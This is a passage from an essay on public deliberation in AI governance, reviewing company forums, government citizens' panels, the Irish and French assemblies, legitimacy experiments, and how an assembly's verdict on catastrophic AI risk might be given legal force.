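Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative and say that the results generalise to each country's population. The organisers weighted the answers by age, sex and education, but this doesn't correct for differences in interest in AI. Almost 60% of the American participants had already used a chatbot, when surveys found that only about one American adult in five had used ChatGPT. This probably affected the results, since people who hadn't used chatbots were generally more cautious about the proposals.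 The gap between users and non-users narrowed during the weekend, but a sample with fewer users might still have ended up more cautious.

### Later forums on agents and wearable devices

Meta's next forum with Stanford, in October 2024, was about AI agents, which carry out tasks for users instead of only answering questions. About 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed 19 proposals. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that they wanted to choose whether an agent remembered their past behaviour, and were less comfortable with agents that completed tasks without showing what they were doing. Participants knew more about AI afterwards, but still had trouble with technical matters such as hallucinations, the false or nonsensical answers that chatbots sometimes give. The ways developers might lose control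 of an AI system are much harder to explain, so an assembly on catastrophic risk would need much more time.

Another forum with Meta dealt with wearable AI devices, such as glasses that can record what the wearer sees. Its 300 American and 250 Indian participants all wanted users to control when the devices collect data, but they disagreed about who should make the rules for public places. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that the Americans preferred to leave this to individuals, while the Indians slightly preferred governments. A company that wanted a verdict for individual choice could therefore get one by picking the right country. Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum.

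In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held its first Industry-Wide Forum, with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, discussed how companies should develop and deploy AI agents. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. However, the lab's *People Shaping AI* says they were open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the agent to get the user's approval before finalising an action.

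This is probably the closest any company exercise came to asking people to accept a risk. Participants named a condition rather than simply saying yes or no, and that kind of answer would be useful in an assembly on catastrophic risk. But the risk was mostly one that users take for their own benefit and can limit by checking what the agent does.

The companies praised the forum but announced no changes to their products. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, and that Cohere already considered these its key areas.

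### OpenAI's grants and Anthropic's constitution

Through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, OpenAI paid ten teams in 2023 to try out democratic ways of deciding how AI systems should behave. One of the projects, Recursive Public, was run by the British think tank Chatham House, the AI Objectives Institute and vTaiwan, a Taiwanese community that helps citizens take part in making policy. It had 528 participants in an international group, 327 in an international youth group and 212 in Taiwan. They used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on each other's.

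In *Recursive Public*, Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023) counted the statements that at least 70% of voters agreed with. When participants set general priorities for AI, 307 of 389 statements (79%) reached that level. The youth group then considered how AI should deal with regional and cultural differences, and only 2 of its 51 statements did. Devine and colleagues suggest that people agree about AI in general but may stop agreeing when they have to make a narrower decision.

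That is plausible, and it suggests that general support for "safe AI" may not mean agreement on a risk ceiling. However, the Taiwanese group discussed much the same subject as the youth group, and 43 of its 75 statements (57%) passed. Who takes part may therefore matter as much as how narrow the question is, and so may the wording of the statements. Participants voted 195 to 74 against the statement that ChatGPT should follow a country's laws even if the country doesn't respect human rights. But they agreed, by 144 to 106, that AI tools in very religious countries should reflect their religious traditions.

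The project recruited people through its own website, social media and newsletters, including the newsletter of Effective Altruism London, a group whose members often worry about AI risk. In the international group, 52% of participants worked in or around AI and about 65% were men. The team didn't claim the sample was representative. vTaiwan instead tries to include every group with a stake in a decision. When it discussed Uber, it included Uber drivers, taxi drivers, passengers and policymakers. This works well when an issue affects a few recognisable groups, but an extinction risk affects everyone, so there is no obvious list of people to invite and a lottery is a fairer way to choose participants.

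*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, funded by another OpenAI grant, for turning public opinion into written policy. The team first used an AI-supported online discussion to find statements that people from different groups agreed on. OpenAI's GPT-4 turned these statements into policy clauses, which experts and members of the public revised before a final vote. The method could quickly produce a set of conditions for releasing a model. But because it starts from points of agreement, the draft put to a vote on risk might leave out the view of a minority that would refuse to accept any chance of extinction.

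The Recursive Public team sent its results to OpenAI, which had not promised to follow them. Devine and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot lacked a body to make the final decision, a role Taiwan's parliament has usually played in vTaiwan's work. They urged OpenAI to connect future deliberations to specific decisions. In January 2024 OpenAI announced a new team to collect public input on how its models should behave.

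In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft a "constitution" for an AI model, as Siu recounts in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025). Participants submitted principles and voted on them through Polis, an online platform, without discussing them face to face. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. It later added one principle from the exercise, about respecting the needs of people with disabilities, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

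This is the clearest example of a company exercise changing a product, but the change was small and Anthropic had no commercial reason to resist it. A principle that delayed a model by six months would be a much better test of whether the company was willing to follow the public against its commercial interest.

### Are companies buying legitimacy?

Claudia Chwalisz, who founded DemocracyNext, asked in a speech in Brussels whether deliberation that a company commissions about itself can ever be real democratic oversight, or whether such exercises are "sophisticated forms of legitimacy-seeking". DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* summarises her reasons for asking. The companies decide what to discuss, often leave out the most important questions, and don't have to follow the results. The exercises often take place only online, with narrow samples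 that sometimes exclude people who know little about AI.

DemocracyNext promotes citizens' assemblies, so it has an interest in showing that the companies' versions fall short. But the exercises support much of what Chwalisz says about the agenda, because participants could improve the products but had no opportunity to reject them. Meta asked how a chatbot should treat its users, not whether Meta should release more powerful models. The Industry-Wide Forum covered agents after the companies had decided to build them.

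Some supporters of public input are open about its commercial advantages. Rose (2026) argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that involving the public would bring AI closer to what society expects, "ease anxiety, and boost adoption". Rose works at IBM but writes in a personal capacity. Wanting products that people trust is not dishonest, but if the aim is to calm people down, the organisers will consider the exercise a failure when participants become more worried, even with good reason.

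Alice Siu, the associate director of the Stanford lab, has made the organisers' case for the forums. She argues that a few people inside each company usually write the rules for its AI in private, under competitive pressure and with blind spots, and that people from different backgrounds can raise questions those teams have missed. On this view, a forum that only advises the company is still better than none. The Stanford lab also has outside organisations check its briefing materials. For the Industry-Wide Forum, these included the CIP and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American group that campaigns on digital rights.

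These are good answers to the suspicion that the forums are a sham. Independent checks make it harder for a company to slant the information, and Siu is surely right that users notice things that engineers don't. But the company still controls the question and isn't obliged to follow the answer. Siu seems to accept part of this objection. She writes that voluntary experiments "aren't enough" and wants policymakers to create frameworks that encourage deliberation.

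Her own example also supports the critics. She begins with press reports that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children until journalists asked about it. By then, Meta had held two forums on generative AI with Stanford, and participants in the first had discussed chatbots and romance. The forums had evidently not opened up how Meta wrote its rules.

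One way to judge whether a company is serious is by what it promises beforehand. It could publish a list of the decisions that depend on the result and say what it will do if participants vote against what it wants. If it then ignored the result, the broken promise would be public. President Moon Jae-in did roughly this with the Korean reactors, but no company appears to have made such a promise for its own exercise.

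How much it matters that a developer commissions the exercise depends on the question. If Meta holds a forum on the tone of its chatbots mainly for good publicity, users may still get a better chatbot. If a developer held one on whether its next model was too dangerous to release, it would be asking people it had selected to answer a question it had written, and might then tell everyone else that the public had agreed. Chwalisz calls the existing exercises important building blocks, which seems fair for questions about products, but a developer shouldn't commission an exercise that asks the public to consent to a catastrophic risk.

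Chwalisz places more hope in local government and points to more than 150 documented examples of "AI localism" around the world. Cities are close to the people they serve and can test a policy on a small scale. They are well placed to decide whether schools should use facial recognition, but they can do little about the danger from a model that a company trains on another continent.

### Panels for governments

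In November 2023, the British government invited politicians, company executives and researchers to Bletchley Park for a summit on the dangers of the most advanced AI. Because the government did not convene a citizens' assembly, Connected by Data, a campaign group, assembled a People's Panel of 11 members of the public. The panel followed the summit's fringe events for several days, questioned experts, and wrote recommendations that included giving citizens a central part in AI governance and training workers for the changes ahead.

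A panel of 11 people can ask good questions but is too small to show what the country thinks. Even a fair lottery for 11 places has about a 57% chance of selecting nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population. The panel also had no official connection to the summit, which was about catastrophic risk and would have been a natural place to ask citizens how much of that risk they would tolerate.

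The Belgian government held a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the EU. Sixty randomly selected residents met for three weekends between February and April to develop a citizens' view of AI in Europe. In March, between two of those weekends, the European Parliament approved the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The panel had started too late to influence the text of the law, though it could still influence how governments applied it.

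Taiwan's government used public deliberation to address scams on social media, where many advertisements showed AI-generated versions of famous people recommending fake investments. According to Participedia, the Ministry of Digital Affairs worked with a Taiwanese research centre to develop what it calls alignment assemblies, which apply the principles of deliberative democracy to questions about AI. In March 2024 the ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, and about 450 people joined an online deliberation. In July, Taiwan passed a law that made platforms do more to verify advertisers and remove fraudulent advertisements.

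Taiwan's exercise led to legislation on its subject faster than any other in the table. It is hard to say how much credit the participants deserve, since the ministry already wanted to act and few voters sympathise with fraudsters. The exercise's success also depended on a visible harm, a fairly cheap remedy, and parliament's ability to amend the law if it didn't work, all of which a vote on catastrophic risk would lack.

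The European Commission's Panel on Democratic Resilience brought together about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states. They met three times over three months and produced 23 recommendations. The Brussels Times reports that the panel covered AI alongside social media, political transparency, civic education, inequality, crisis preparedness and other subjects. The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work, which commits it to very little. Three sessions on so many subjects would have been far too few for the members to examine catastrophic risk.

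California has made a firmer promise to use what residents say. In May 2026, the state asked them how AI was affecting their jobs and what the government should do about it, and planned live discussions with some of them for the summer. An order from the governor tells state departments to use the findings "to the extent practicable", according to *California wants to hear from you* (Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, 2026), but departments can still decide what is practicable. Anyone in California can also take part, so the comments may come mainly from people who already feel strongly, and a union or company could ask its members or staff to contribute.

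### Stanford's poll on the Colorado law

Stanford organised its own poll in October 2025, which avoided the difficulty of having a company commission it. Colorado had passed a law on algorithms that help make important decisions about people, and many other states were considering AI laws. Participants discussed the use of AI in workplaces, health care and housing. They also considered what rights consumers should have and what the law should require of companies that develop or use these systems.

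The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compared 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado with control groups of 273 and 67, respectively.

The poll measured the views of Coloradans, who would live under the law, less precisely than those of the national sample because the Colorado groups were very small. For an evenly divided question, the margin of error is about 7 points for the 202 national participants and about 14 points for the 52 Coloradans. Participants and controls would have to differ by about 9 points nationally, and about 18 in Colorado, before chance became an unlikely explanation. The lab could detect smaller effects by measuring how much each person's answers changed between the two questionnaires.

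Colorado has since replaced the law that participants discussed. Governor Jared Polis had a working group negotiate the replacement. Its discussions became more frequent at the start of 2026, and the members agreed unanimously after settling disputes over liability, appeals and definitions, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). The new law removes companies' special duty to avoid "algorithmic discrimination" and instead applies the state's existing discrimination laws. Companies that use these algorithms no longer have to write a detailed risk management policy or complete a long impact assessment. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) adds that the law exempts low-stakes and routine decisions.

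The organisers could not have known how soon the state would replace the law. The law could easily change after an assembly on AI risk, too. If members accepted a model because the law required an impact assessment, and legislators then removed the requirement, everyone would face a greater risk than the members had accepted. Their resolution should therefore list the laws and safeguards it depends on, and lapse if the government weakens them.

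### The Swiss assembly and the question nobody asked

The EPFL assembly is the best evidence of which issues citizens choose when the organisers let them. In a survey before the assembly, 63% of the 734 respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% were as concerned about job losses. When they chose priorities for Swiss policy, 21.3% of the answers were for preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI and 9.1% were for preventing unemployment.

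The 40 members then met for four days and settled on five issues. One was work, for which they proposed a tax on companies whose AI causes lasting job losses. Loss of control was not one of the five, though the members wrote in their introduction that AI should be a "good servant, bad master" and called for limits on its ability to make decisions autonomously. The 20 proposals don't specify those limits or who should enforce them. The closest proposal is for a law with an independent body to check that companies follow good practice.

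The members may still have been worried, as there are other possible explanations for their choice of subjects. They heard about the history of AI, how it works, the energy and data it needs, Swiss AI projects, digital sovereignty and data security. The EPFL AI Center's account doesn't mention any presentation devoted to catastrophic risk. Members may also have preferred problems that Switzerland could solve, since the companies that build the most powerful models are in other countries. A group that has four days to produce a list of proposals will also naturally choose subjects on which proposals are easy to write.

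The assembly also shows that a university can have interests of its own. The members asked for lasting public funding for AI research, and gave as examples EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped to build. An EPFL professor had given the introductory talk, and the university's AI centre helped to pay for the assembly. The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they didn't feel pushed. They may have agreed with the 57% of survey respondents who trusted universities to develop AI responsibly. But few people would have accepted the same rating as proof of neutrality if Meta had held an assembly that recommended more money for Meta.

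As in Meta's forums, participants said they had a more favourable view of AI by the end. This assembly met in person, had a different commissioner, and didn't use AI in its deliberations, so the change isn't limited to company events or online platforms. But all these exercises taught people mainly about ordinary uses of AI. Nobody has tested whether several days of testimony about extinction, with witnesses on both sides, would change people's views in the same way.

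The organisers of a future assembly could test at little cost why the Swiss members did not raise loss of control. They could give half the members the usual introduction to AI and the other half one that included the main arguments about catastrophic risk, then compare which issues each half chose. If the second half listed loss of control, the Swiss members probably left it out more because of the programme than because of their priorities. The two halves could then exchange briefings before voting on a risk ceiling.

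The CIP's 2023 ranking exercise was about making AI safe, which is closer to consenting to AI risk, but the CIP didn't ask anyone to accept a risk. Landemore proposes a global assembly to decide how fast frontier AI should develop, which would be closer still, but nobody has convened one yet.

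## Giving the verdict force: assemblies, legislatures and referendums

An assembly's vote has legal consequences only if a statute or a constitution attaches some. Without such a law, a developer would gain no new legal right if a hundred randomly chosen citizens voted to accept a yearly risk of 1 in a million from its frontier model, and it could still go ahead if they voted to refuse. Lawmakers could give the vote legal consequences in at least five ways, and their choice also affects who has to answer for the decision if it ends in disaster.

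### Five links between a vote and the law

Most assemblies only advise. A minister reads the report, decides whether to license the model, and answers for the decision in parliament and at the next election. The members' vote doesn't change who is responsible, but it affects how easily the minister can defend the decision. After an accident, a minister who had followed a 70 to 30 vote in favour could cite it, while one who had overridden a 70 to 30 vote against would struggle to justify licensing the model.

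A law can also oblige the government to reply. Belgium's German-speaking community has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019, and its parliament must debate the recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any. France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE) has replied to citiz.ns' proposals using a simple form, on which it marks each one as kept, partly kept or not kept, explains why, and quotes the relevant passage of the council's resolution. The government still makes the decision and is accountable for the result. But officials can miss a deadline that carries no penalty, so a law on AI could say that a licence takes effect only after the government has published its reply.

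A referendum puts the assembly's proposal to the voters. The warehouse supervisor's sister, who had no chance to refuse under the lottery, could then vote against it, although she would still bear the risk if she lost. Voters can't be removed from office, so after a disaster most of the blame would fall on whoever called the referendum and wrote the question. Oregon's legislature connected assemblies and referendums in another way when it set up the Citizens' Initiative Review in 2009. A small panel of randomly selected voters studied a ballot measure and wrote a page about it for the pamphlet that the state sends to every voter.

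Lawmakers could instead let an assembly block or delay the release of an AI model but not approve one. Britain's unelected House of Lords can similarly delay most bills for about a year, after which the elected House of Commons can pass them without its agreement. Delay suits an extinction risk fairly well, because people can end a mistaken delay but may not be able to undo a mistaken release. If the assembly raised no objection and the model then killed people, the ministers who licensed it would be accountable. If the assembly delayed a model that would have prevented some other disaster, its members would share responsibility with the legislators who could have overruled them, but only the legislators would face the voters.

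Finally, a legislature could delegate the decision, so that the assembly's vote granted or refused the licence. The members would then have the most power over the outcome but face the fewest consequences for it, since by the time of an accident they would be back at their jobs, probably with the same legal immunity as jurors. Some politicians might like the arrangement for that reason, so a law that delegated the decision should also require a minister to sign the licence.

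All of this assumes that people survive, because no minister could resign and no court could award damages after human extinction. The prospect of blame can therefore help only beforehand, by making officials careful. For this kind of risk, having to defend a decision in public before the release is more useful than an inquiry after it.

A government can also simply promise to obey the verdict, as South Korea's president did over the two reactors. In some countries that promise would be legally doubtful. English courts don't let ministers give up in advance a discretion that an act of Parliament gives them. If an AI act made the technology secretary responsible for deciding on licences, and she announced that she would follow an assembly whatever it decided, the losing side could ask a court to quash her decision. To prevent that, Parliament would have to write the assembly's role into the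 act.

### Ireland's vote on abortion

In 2016 Ireland's parliament set up its best-known citizens' assembly, made up of 99 citizens under a Supreme Court judge, Mary Laffoy. They spent five weekends on the Eighth Amendment to the constitution, which since 1983 had given a pregnant woman and her unborn child an equal right to life and so ruled out abortion in almost every case. Only voters could change the amendment, by referendum.

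They voted in April 2017. The Journal's *Citizens' Assembly recommends abortion to be allowed without restrictions* reports that 87% opposed keeping the amendment as it stood, and that the assembly chose to replace or amend it rather than repeal it. It also reports that a smaller majority, 57%, wanted the new text to let parliament legislate on abortion, while the rest preferred to settle the matter in the constitution. The next day, members approved 13 grounds for a legal termination. Irish Legal News' *Citizens’ Assembly backs liberalisation of abortion law* records that 64% supported allowing abortion with "no restriction as to reasons" and 36% opposed it.

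Taking the votes one after another caused confusion. Campaigners had called for "repeal" for years, so some saw the vote to replace the amendment as a defeat. I-CONnect's *Considering the First Phase of Ireland’s Citizen Assembly* explains that the members' intention became clear only from their later votes for a more liberal law. An assembly on AI risk that voted first on whether any risk was acceptable, and a day later on the conditions, could cause the same trouble, because a headline about the first vote would reach far more people than the conditions.

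The members' verdict did not itself change the law. Laffoy told them that acting on it would require a referendum, according to Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly reconvenes for final time*. Opponents hoped to stop the process before it reached a referendum. According to Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government*, the Pro Life Campaign called the assembly a "farce" and wanted the parliamentary committee receiving its report to investigate the assembly first. Instead, the committee of 21 legislators spent autumn 2017 hearing its own witnesses. It backed abortion without restriction up to 12 weeks, but rejected some of the grounds for later abortions that the assembly had approved. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters agreed to remove the amendment, and parliament passed the new law that December.

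Each body could have stopped the change, and the elected politicians made their own case for it. Legislators who disliked the result couldn't say that the assembly had forced it on the country, and voters had been able to vote against it. The process was also slow, with thirteen months between the assembly's ballots and the referendum and another seven before the law. An AI developer could release several models in that time, so a referendum could settle a risk ceiling but not individual releases.

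The British think tank Policy Exchange doubts that assemblies are a good guide to what voters want. Its *Citizens' Assemblies* claims that voters rejected an assembly's recommendation in 58% of the cases that went to a vote, and that assemblies were on average 25 points more progressive than the public. It adds that they are likely to do worst on emotive subjects such as abortion. In Ireland, the assembly took the same side as the voters on abortion but was about 20 points more liberal. In the assembly ballot that best matches the referendum, 87% of members opposed keeping the abortion amendment, while 66.4% of voters took the liberal side in the referendum. Another assembly ballot, in which 64% of members took the liberal side, was closer to the referendum result but was on a different question.

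The number of assembly proposals that voters have rejected also depends on what counts as a rejection. The first citizens' assembly, in British Columbia, proposed a new voting system, and in 2005 almost 58% of voters supported it. The proposal still failed, because the government had required 60%. An assembly may also be right when voters disagree with it, since its members have heard weeks of evidence and most voters haven't. But a government can't use that defence if it wants to present the members' vote as the public's permission. If members were 20 points more willing than the public to accept AI risk, a 70% vote to accept it would mean the public was evenly split.

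In March 2024 Irish voters rejected two further amendments that grew out of another citizens' assembly, on gender equality, although all the large parties had supported both. The vote was 67.7% against extending the constitution's protection of the family beyond marriage to other "durable relationships", and 73.9% against replacing a passage about women's duties in the home with one about care within families.

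The text put to voters differed from what the assembly had recommended. On care, members had wanted to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support carers. The government's text said only that the state would "strive to support" care in families, and some carers and disability campaigners opposed it as too weak. Similarly, an assembly on AI might demand that inspectors have the power to halt a release, and ministers might then put to voters a text that commits the government only to try to consider the inspectors' views. Members should see the final wording and have the right to say publicly whether it is still their proposal.

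### France's promise to pass proposals on unfiltered

President Emmanuel Macron announced a citizens' convention on climate in April 2019. Its 150 members had to find ways of cutting France's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40% below 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". They produced 149 proposals over seven sessions. Of the valid votes on their report, 95% were for adopting it (Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat, 2020).

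Macron had promised to submit proposals "sans filtre" (without a filter) to a referendum or to parliament. Pech and Pisani-Ferry (2020), in *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*, describe the promise as covering the most fully developed proposals, which left room to dispute which proposals qualified. The members of the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat understood the promise more strictly, and wrote to their fellow citizens that "without a filter" meant without rewording or adaptation.

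Even if the president had fully kept this promise, he could not have guaranteed the result. The French constitution voids any instruction that binds how a member of parliament votes, so deputies were free to change whatever reached them. The special committee on the climate bill began by hearing nine of the convention's members, according to the record of the Assemblée nationale. But the committee was considering the government's bill, in which ministers had already rewritten or left out many of the convention's proposals.

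The convention's constitutional proposals failed at different stages. Mehr Demokratie's *Recommendations of the French Climate Assembly* lists the texts that members wanted to put to a referendum. One, which 76% supported, would have amended the constitution's preamble to state that other rights must not endanger the environment. Macron refused it. Another, which 85% supported, would have committed the Republic to guaranteeing biodiversity and the fight against climate change. Macron accepted it, but the two houses of parliament couldn't agree on its wording and the referendum never took place.

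Estimates of how many proposals the government adopted vary widely because people count different things. In June 2020, Macron accepted 146 of the 149, or 98%, but that figure includes every proposal he didn't refuse outright. Ministers later spoke of about a hundred measures completed or under way, including those adopted only in part. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) cites a count by the political scientist Dimitri Courant, who found that the government had rejected 53% of the proposals and watered down or modified another 37%. That leaves about 10%, or 15 proposals, unchanged.

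The last figure is the right one by the members' own definition of the promise. Someone who wants to know whether the convention influenced policy at all could fairly use 47%. All of these counts weight proposals equally, so a ban on heated café terraces counts as much as compulsory renovation of the country's buildings. Any such percentage would be misleading for a vote on AI risk, because the government could adopt nine of the members' ten conditions for accepting a model and leave out the power to switch it off.

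The members met again in February 2021 and rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. That May, a deputy asked the environment minister about the promise on behalf of a member of the public (Paula Forteza, *Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC*, 2021). She renewed the question the following January, but it lapsed in June 2022, when her term ended. Deputies have a right to a written answer, but ministers face no penalty for failing to give one.

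Six committees of the House of Commons commissioned Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020. Its 108 members recommended ways to reach net zero emissions by 2050, a target that parliament had already set, but nobody had promised to adopt their recommendations. The committees could use the report to question ministers, but the government hadn't asked for it and had no obligation to act on it. A similar assembly on AI would help legislators ask better questions, and its members would be less likely to feel cheated than if they had been promised action, but a developer could ignore it completely.

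### Whether the public accepts the verdict

Winners tend to think a decision was fair however it came about, so researchers who study legitimacy look mainly at losers. Germann and colleagues ran an online experiment with 1,309 Irish adults and published their analysis plan before collecting the data. Participants first said whether they supported a basic income of €200 a week for every adult. They then read an invented account of how Ireland decided the matter, which always ended with the decision they opposed. In some versions, a citizens' assembly first made a recommendation, which parliament or a referendum then followed or rejected.

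In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022) told 3,102 people in Belgium about a similar process in which 50 citizens advised the Flemish government on how to spend €10 million on transport. The government took all, half or none of their advice. Unlike the Irish participants, the Belgians didn't always get an outcome they disliked. The table compares each result with a decision made without an assembly.

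| The assembly's advice | Fairness, Ireland (0 to 10) | Acceptance, Ireland (0 to 10) | Fairness, Belgium (1 to 7) | Acceptance, Belgium (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | +0.96 | +0.58 | +0.64 | +0.45 |
| Ignored | +0.45 | +0.14 (could be chance) | −0.64 | −0.53 |

In both experiments, an assembly helped when politicians followed it, but the results differed when they didn't. In Ireland, people still thought the process somewhat fairer than having no assembly. In Belgium, they thought it less fair, and their trust in the Flemish government fell by about a quarter of a point. The Irish participants may have been used to parliament or the voters having the last word, while the Belgians read about a government that asked for advice and then rejected it. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

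Support for the Belgian government also fell, by 0.15 to 0.32 points, when it took half of the advice, though Van Dijk and Lefevere treat this result as exploratory. It matters because partial adoption is common. They cite an OECD review of 55 mini-publics, in which all the recommendations were implemented in about four in ten cases, some in five in ten, and none in one in ten. In a Spanish study of 39 participation exercises, all the recommendations were carried out in only one in ten. A government that treated an assembly on AI as France treated its climate convention could therefore have less public trust than if it had never held one.

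Referendums had a larger effect than assemblies. When voters instead of parliament made the final decision, the Irish participants rated its fairness 1.49 points higher and were 1.17 points more willing to accept it. Germann and colleagues had expected people to mind less if voters overturned an assembly's recommendation than if politicians did, but they found no clear difference. Holding an assembly helped mainly among people who distrusted politicians, who are also the people a government would most need to persuade before exposing them to a risk.

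A later experiment with 1,308 Irish residents suggests that these gains are easily lost. An assembly that closely mirrored the population made the process seem considerably fairer. When participants learned that people who disagreed with them were over-represented by 5 percentage points, the gain fell by about half, and at 20 points it disappeared. As the section on selection explained, a four-point gap between supporters' and opponents' rates of accepting an invitation can produce a bias of more than 12 points. An organiser who published that figure would lose much of the assembly's appeal to the under-represented side.

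People don't always value selection by lottery. Jacobs and Kaufmann, in *The right kind of participation?*, found that a mini-public made a decision seem more legitimate than no participation, but no more legitimate than a process open to anyone who wanted to join. A developer could conclude that an open online consultation might win it as much public approval as a carefully drawn assembly for much less money, but the consultation would be far worse evidence of what the population thinks.

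People tend to prefer assemblies that advise to ones that make binding decisions. In *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024) showed 6,057 people in the United States, Ireland and Finland pairs of imaginary mini-publics and asked them to choose. People were 4.1 percentage points less likely to choose one that made binding decisions than one that advised elected officials. They were 5.7 points more likely to choose one that included politicians and other officials than one with citizens alone. They also preferred larger groups and clearer majorities. These effects were modest. People who had taken part in a mini-public were more open to giving such bodies power.

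*Perception of the legitimacy of citizens' assemblies in deeply divided places* reports that in Northern Ireland, by contrast, the public supports decision-making by a citizens' assembly even when it reaches a decision they dislike, although people with strong ideological views are less keen. The elected politicians interviewed for the study opposed handing over decisions and preferred to receive recommendations. Voters there may have less to lose by trying something else, because their power-sharing government has repeatedly collapsed.

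None of these studies tested whether people would accept a risk to their lives. Someone who accepts losing a vote on basic income might not accept losing one that exposed her children to a chance of extinction. Participants in the studies were also all told about the assembly, whereas most people would hear of a real one only in passing, if at all. Saude and Suiter (2025) warn that the evidence on communicating mini-publics' results to the wider public is limited and mixed, and that climate assemblies can have no effect on the public or even a negative one.

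### What a legislature can do that an assembly can't

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 1 December 2026. He warned that AI was approaching the point of improving itself without human direction. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and proposed an international agreement with four guardrails. Under one, developers would tell governments and the public about the risks. Under another, independent experts would check how developers manage them. The public would therefore learn about the risks, but the plan includes no way of asking people how much risk they accept.

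Some supporters of assemblies agree with Burnham about where authority should lie. RIFS (2025), a research institute in Potsdam, says that decisions rightly remain with parliament because citizens' assemblies "lack the democratic legitimacy for binding decisions". It values them for showing politicians what matters to people and which solutions might win a majority. An assembly that advised Burnham's cabinet committee on a risk ceiling would be compatible with his principle, because its members, chosen by lottery, would state how much risk they could accept and elected ministers would decide what to do.

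Legislators can claim authority because voters chose them. Under Lafont's critique of mini-publics, an assembly can't easily claim the same authority just because its members resemble the public. Legislatures also control public money. If an assembly accepted a model on condition that the state employ 200 inspectors, only a legislature could raise the taxes to pay them. The French convention proposed a 4% tax on large dividends to help fund the fight against climate change, but Macron refused it, along with two other proposals. If nobody funds a condition, people are exposed to more risk than the assembly's members agreed to.

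A legislature can also compel people who disagree with it. It can make it a crime to train a model without a licence, let inspectors enter a data centre, and fine a company until it obeys. An assembly cannot enforce its decisions. If a developer broke the conditions of a release, former members could complain to the newspapers, but they would need a regulator with legal powers to stop the developer.

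Voters' power to remove legislators is most useful before a catastrophe. An elected politician who supports a risky release knows that a smaller accident could end her career, while an assembly member faces no penalty for voting carelessly. The politician's opponents will also look for evidence against her decision.

Courts can check both kinds of body, mostly by reviewing laws and government decisions. In the United States and Ireland, judges can strike down a law that violates the constitution. British judges can't strike down an act of parliament, but they can quash a minister's decision if the process was unfair or the minister ignored something relevant. They might do so if a minister relied on an assembly whose briefing the developer had secretly written. An objector would struggle to get an assembly's vote into court without an official decision to challenge.

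A popular vote doesn't protect a government from the courts either. Swiss voters narrowly rejected a new climate law in 2021. Three years later the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had failed to protect people from climate change, and it didn't accept democratic choice as a complete answer. Someone who had refused an AI risk might similarly argue that neither an assembly nor a referendum could relieve the state of its duty to protect her life. She would have to win before the AI system was released, but the Swiss case took more than seven years from the first complaint.

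### Lasting groups and temporary assemblies

An essay on the Knight First Amendment Institute's site criticises the focus on sortition. It argues that democracy depends on lasting groups, such as parties, unions, churches and social movements, in which people work out what they want and learn to compromise. In its account, losers accept defeat because they expect to negotiate again and sometimes win, which a temporary assembly can't offer them. The essay describes Macron's assemblies as an apparently failed attempt to calm public discontent.

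One of its examples is an algorithm that decides which American patients receive donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donors' families forced their way in. After ten years, the groups had a compromise that most of them could accept. Another example is ISAIAH, a coalition of churches, mosques, childcare providers and others in Minnesota. It helped to pass a large package of social legislation in 2023, when its allies had a one-seat majority in the state senate.

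The Irish case supports this argument. Campaigners for abortion rights existed long before the assembly, and the Coalition to Repeal the Eighth Amendment used its report to demand a referendum. The French members had no comparable movement behind all 149 of their proposals. An assembly on AI risk would need unions, patients' groups or campaigners who would still be active two years later and would notice if a minister dropped one of its conditions.

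But the argument about losers applies poorly to extinction. People accept defeat because they expect another round, and a catastrophe might prevent one. Ten years is also far too long to negotiate over a technology that changes every few months. Lasting groups also favour people who are already organised. AI developers have lobbyists and a strong common interest, while the people a disaster would kill have nothing in common except that they are alive. A lottery gives some of those people a hearing they probably wouldn't get through organised politics.

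### Frazier's council and the power of federal contracts

Frazier's plan would give its randomly selected council influence through federal contracts, so no legislature would have to hand over the power to make laws. Developers could win those contracts only by adopting one of three constitutions, which the council would select from submitted drafts. AI companies, universities, non-profit groups and any member of the public with 100,000 signatures could submit drafts.

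The choices would last for two years. If AI's capabilities outgrew a constitution before then, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could call the council together and suggest amendments. Each new council could keep, amend or replace its predecessor's choices. This partly answers the Knight essay's objection, because the council would outlast any one group of members and could respond to a new model within weeks. Rose mentions the idea as a possible move from public input towards public oversight.

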